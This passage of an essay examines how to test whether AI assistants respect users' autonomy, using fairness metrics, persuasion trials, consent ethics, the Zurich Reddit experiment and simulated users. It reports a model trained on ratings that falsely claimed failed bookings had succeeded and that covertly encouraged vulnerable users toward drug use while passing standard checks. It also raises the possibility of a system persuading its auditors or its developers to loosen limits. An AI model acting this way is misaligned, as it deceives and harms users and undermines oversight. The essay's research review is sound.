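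| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Others the tool flags | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flagged people who would reoffend | 80% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged people who would reoffend | 20% | 6% |

The tool is fair if fairness means catching the same share of reoffenders, and wrongly flagging the same share of non-reoffenders, in both groups. It is unfair if fairness means flagging the same share of each group, or if it means that people with the same result are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they are in. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot meet any two of these three definitions unless it is no better than chance. This conflict was part of the dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company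 Northpointe over COMPAS, a real tool of this kind, and their data could not settle which definition to use.

In 2019, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause gave members of the public a short series of tests to find which mathematical definition of fairness best fitted each person's judgements about predictions of crime and skin cancer. The simplest definition, which requires flagging the same share of each group, fitted best in both cases, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives. But people's agreement with a definition does not make it right. If one group really has more skin cancer, a clinic that diagnosed both groups at the same rate would either miss cancers in that group or tell healthy people in the other that they were ill.

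Autonomy resembles fairness more than privacy, because several plausible definitions give opposite results in the same case. When the assistant strengthens Alice's craving without removing any restaurants, the number of options she has stays the same, but the assistant may fail a test based on how she came to have the craving. If a law merely required assistants to respect autonomy, developers could comply with it in incompatible ways, which is the problem Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe for non-discrimination. A survey might show which definition most people accept, but people could favour one that is easy to understand and wrong in important cases.

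Autonomy is in one respect harder to measure than fairness. Anyone can calculate all three measures of fairness from the same numbers in the table above, which is why mathematicians could prove that they conflict. Each measure of autonomy needs different facts, and some of these, such as what Alice would think if she knew how her craving arose, appear in no table. There is also less practice to build on. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) say that people who build machine-learning systems have not yet widely adopted the concept, and offer a list of questions to ask at each stage of development instead of a formula.

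Kanwal and Tran's budget for changes in preference looks similar to differential privacy, since someone has to choose the limit in both. But differential privacy works because engineers control the randomness, and they don't control how Alice reacts to a message. A proof that the assistant stays within its budget would therefore depend on a model of her that could be wrong. Privacy is still a good model for narrower guarantees, because engineers do control what information the assistant receives. For example, a developer could prove that the part of the assistant that writes Alice's reminders never receives data about her mood. The assistant then could not tailor a reminder to a bad day, and nobody would need to study Alice to be sure of it.

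## Can tests on people be trusted and permitted?

Guarantees that don't depend on anyone's reactions are attractive partly because tests on people have limits of their own. A system that influences people can also influence what they tell a researcher. Researchers may also have to let a system manipulate someone in order to test for manipulation.

### When a system can influence its own test

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, asks in *Consent across power differentials* (2024) how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have a lot of control over. He worries that the powerful party can manipulate any indicator of respect, even inadvertently. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in each situation. Suppose she lets the child choose between the park and a film, knowing that the child will pick whichever she sounds keener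 on. Her tone of voice then decides the matter, and she can't avoid using one tone or another when she offers the choice.

The babysitter in this example means well, but Kumar thinks greater intelligence, speed or knowledge is enough to create the problem, even for someone who acts out of love. He suggests that respect requires giving people time to object, change their minds and notice things they missed at first. The only true solution may be to reduce the inequality of power and make decisions together, but he says he has no complete answer.

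A formula is also an indicator, so the argument applies to any formula with an input that the assistant can change. The argument is weaker against a test that outsiders run, because an assistant can steer Alice's answers to a questionnaire only if something, such as training on users' ratings, has taught it which behaviour leads to good answers.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those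 users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A trial with 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%. If it included a few, their ratings would make the model look better. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, since the model scored about the same as before training. When the researchers used another AI system to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

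The researchers had written the vulnerable users to be gullible, so the experiment shows what behaviour training can produce but not how many real people would reward that behaviour. They say that repeating it with real users would be very costly and might be unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead real judges about factual and coding questions.

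Later work used real changes of opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict which reply would persuade someone most, then used it to pick replies for two openly available chatbots. The chatbots moved people's opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy.

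### What trials have measured

Trials can detect influence by current AI systems. Across three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive model moved opinions by 11.8 points. In a follow-up on one model a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

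Other trials have measured what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 participants, in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and across 15 versions in the first study the correlation was only 0.05. So a trial that recorded only Alice's opinions about burgers might be a poor guide to what she would order. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned this without studying people.

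Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. A chatbot argued for a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two versions of the chatbot had the same hidden goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information on cards.

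In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them, so counting manipulative replies would have predicted the chatbot's effect poorly. The count might still be a fair measure of disrespect, since Akbulut and colleagues hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs her even if the attempt fails. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial in one country may not be enough.

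The most realistic of these trials is somewhat reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a chatbot that the researchers built and 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved those users' views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

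Four in ten users in the secret group never encountered the argument, because few conversations offered an opening. Alice's assistant would have far more openings, since she talks to it about food every day, though that might not matter much. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

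### Harms too rare for a trial to find

These trials estimate average effects. An assistant could leave the average user unaffected and still do serious harm to a few.

Suppose it harms a fraction p of its users. The probability that a trial with n people contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. If researchers see no case, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this probability less than 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

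(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If nobody in a trial of 300 people comes to harm, the true rate could still be one in 100. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 people. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 10,000 people harmed.

Even the largest persuasion trial would provide limited evidence of safety. If none of its 76,977 participants had come to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about one in 26,000, but only for short conversations with a mixture of 19 models. If the participants had been divided equally among the models, each model would have had about 4,050, and the limit for any one model would be about one in 1,350.

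The calculation assumes that researchers recognise every case. If they would miss half, they need twice as many people. Some cases would be easy to miss because people sometimes defend choices they never made. The calculation also assumes that the harm never happens without the assistant. Suppose one person in 1,000 would fall out with her family during the trial anyway, and the assistant raises this to 1.1 in 1,000, which is again an increase of one in 10,000. Researchers would need about 1.6 million people with the assistant and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard.

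Researchers could need fewer participants if they recruited the people most at risk. If a harm that affects one user in 10,000 falls entirely on a vulnerable 2% of users, the rate among them is one in 200, and about 600 of them would be enough. But the researchers would have to know who these people were, and might not be allowed to expose them to the risk.

Records of ordinary use cover many more people than a trial does. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found apparent harms at rates of one in several thousand, which most trials would be too small to detect. But such records show harm only after it has happened.

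If a theorem shows that an assistant cannot harm anyone the model describes, it covers even the one user in 10,000 whom a test on a sample of people could miss. This is an advantage provided that the model describes her correctly, but a modeller who has never met anyone like her may well leave out whatever makes her vulnerable.

### Slow effects and more capable systems

A short trial can also miss harms that take years to appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some psychological harms may emerge only after sustained use, or when people lose the tool.

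Eight weeks is long by the standards of this research, and Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. They had planned another survey four weeks later but sensibly dropped it to save money because the first effect was so small, so we don't know what happened next. Nothing in the trial suggests that influence keeps accumulating, but eight weeks of data cannot rule it out. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, ten years would add about 2.2, an enormous change. A ten-year trial could rule this out, but its results would arrive long after the developer had replaced the assistant.

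Tests of one assistant may also reveal little about its successor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for them. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further. In a later study, the researchers limited a chatbot to messages of human length, written at human speed. It then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and 4.2 points worse than the chatbots without those limits. Changes in speed and message length alone could therefore make an earlier result out of date.

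A model's size is not a reliable guide to its persuasiveness either. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because the developer had trained one of them further.

The researchers who ran the debating experiment warn that an AI system with bad aims might persuade the people who audit it. The testers would then be in the same position as the child in Kumar's problem. A formal limit on what a system may do has an advantage here, because persuasion can't change what a theorem proves. But a more capable system might find ways to influence people that the formula doesn't cover, or persuade its developers to relax the limit.

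### What consent does to the result

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, made respect for persons a principle of research ethics. Bit by Bit's *Respect for Persons* explains that researchers should treat people as autonomous and give extra protection to people with diminished autonomy. They should not do things to people without consent, even things they believe are harmless or beneficial. Researchers could therefore fail to respect Alice's autonomy by secretly testing whether an assistant respects it.

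However, telling her about the test may change how she reacts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notice they saw was different.

| What participants saw | Average change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
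| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the aim halved the effect. Researchers who described a trial's purpose this fully would therefore underestimate how much the same chatbot would influence people who didn't know that purpose. They would still detect the influence, and ordinary consent forms disclose much less.

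Most researchers compromise. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about. In the petition studies, the chatbots hid their aim and the researchers explained it afterwards. By contrast, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) told participants beforehand that an AI system would try to persuade them. General consent resembles the method test of self-endorsement, in which Alice accepts a kind of influence in advance without knowing when she will meet it. Such consent seems respectful enough if the influence is mild and the researchers explain it promptly.

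But consent does not make every test acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues say it is indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented charities, funds and supplements and asked participants to risk only small bonuses. Researchers could not let a therapy chatbot encourage recovering addicts to take drugs in order to measure how many would. They therefore have the least direct evidence about some of the worst harms, and the rule that protects vulnerable people can also keep them out of the trials most likely to show how they are affected.

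### The experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich experimented on people without their consent. It posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder reports that the team posted 1,783 comments.

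The researchers posted the comments as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they explain that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They had checked every comment for harm and thought the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their instructions to the AI system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

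The forum's moderators complained, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university also judged the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, given what could be learned from them. The researchers nevertheless decided not to publish. *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

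In the team's defence, people who post on this forum ask to have their views challenged, but they had not agreed to hear false life stories from a machine, and some might have told it about real experiences in return. The claim that the study could not have been done otherwise also looks too strong now that Velez and colleagues have studied hidden persuasion over eight weeks with people who had agreed to take part. Their participants knew they were in a study and may have been more guarded than Reddit users, but that seems a small drawback to accept for the sake of consent. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's users.

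### Simulated people

Researchers can manipulate a simulated Alice without wronging anyone and run her through the same month a thousand times. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model and two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 real people. The simulations predicted the participants' answers to a long social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations would match them 68% of the time.

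This is impressive, but it concerns answers to survey questions, not how people change under pressure. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites evidence closer to persuasion: when language models judged the persuasiveness of arguments, their judgements correlated fairly well with people's. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also sees substantial promise in training language models with simulated users.

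Comparisons with real conversations are less encouraging. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the chatbot used manipulative techniques more often, whether or not the researchers had told it to. They think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from the real ones. The simulation therefore distorted the chatbot's behaviour as well as the participants'.

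Even predictions based on records of real people can be wrong. Before their trial, Velez and colleagues replayed the opening messages of participants' earlier conversations to see how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. It did so in 23% to 30% of the test conversations. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the secret group to encounter the subject at least once, but only a third had after five weeks of the trial.

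Simulations are most useful for finding faults. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users alone that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, and a developer who saw this would have good reason to change the training. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence, because the simulated users may lack a weakness that a real person has. Developers need data from real people, including vulnerable ones, to check for that, and they need new data whenever a new assistant influences people in a new way.

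### What can go wrong with an untested formula

Relying on a formula may seem safer if trials are too small, too short and sometimes unethical. Supporters of human studies reply that errors in an untested formula go unnoticed.

Suppose a developer defines respect as never reducing the number of options, proves that Alice's assistant satisfies the definition, and runs no trials. The assistant then strengthens the cravings of half its users. Because the proof is correct and the assistant's score is perfect, the developer has no reason to look further. If researchers interviewed ten users about how their eating had changed, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one had been affected. A trial that would almost certainly miss a harm to one person in 10,000 can easily catch a mistake that affects half of all users, provided the researchers know what to ask.

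Training on ratings illustrates the danger, because a thumbs-up is a very simple formula for whether an assistant has served someone well. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model's score rose throughout training as its behaviour became more harmful. The researchers discovered the harm by examining the model's replies.

Supporters of formal criteria can accept this and still want fewer trials. Researchers can often test a formula's assumptions without manipulating anyone, for example by checking whether people understand the settings through which they consent to reminders. Some checks need no human subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. But an assistant that manipulates only vulnerable users would pass unless some of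 the questions sounded like theirs. To write those questions, the auditors would have to know how vulnerable people talk to an assistant.
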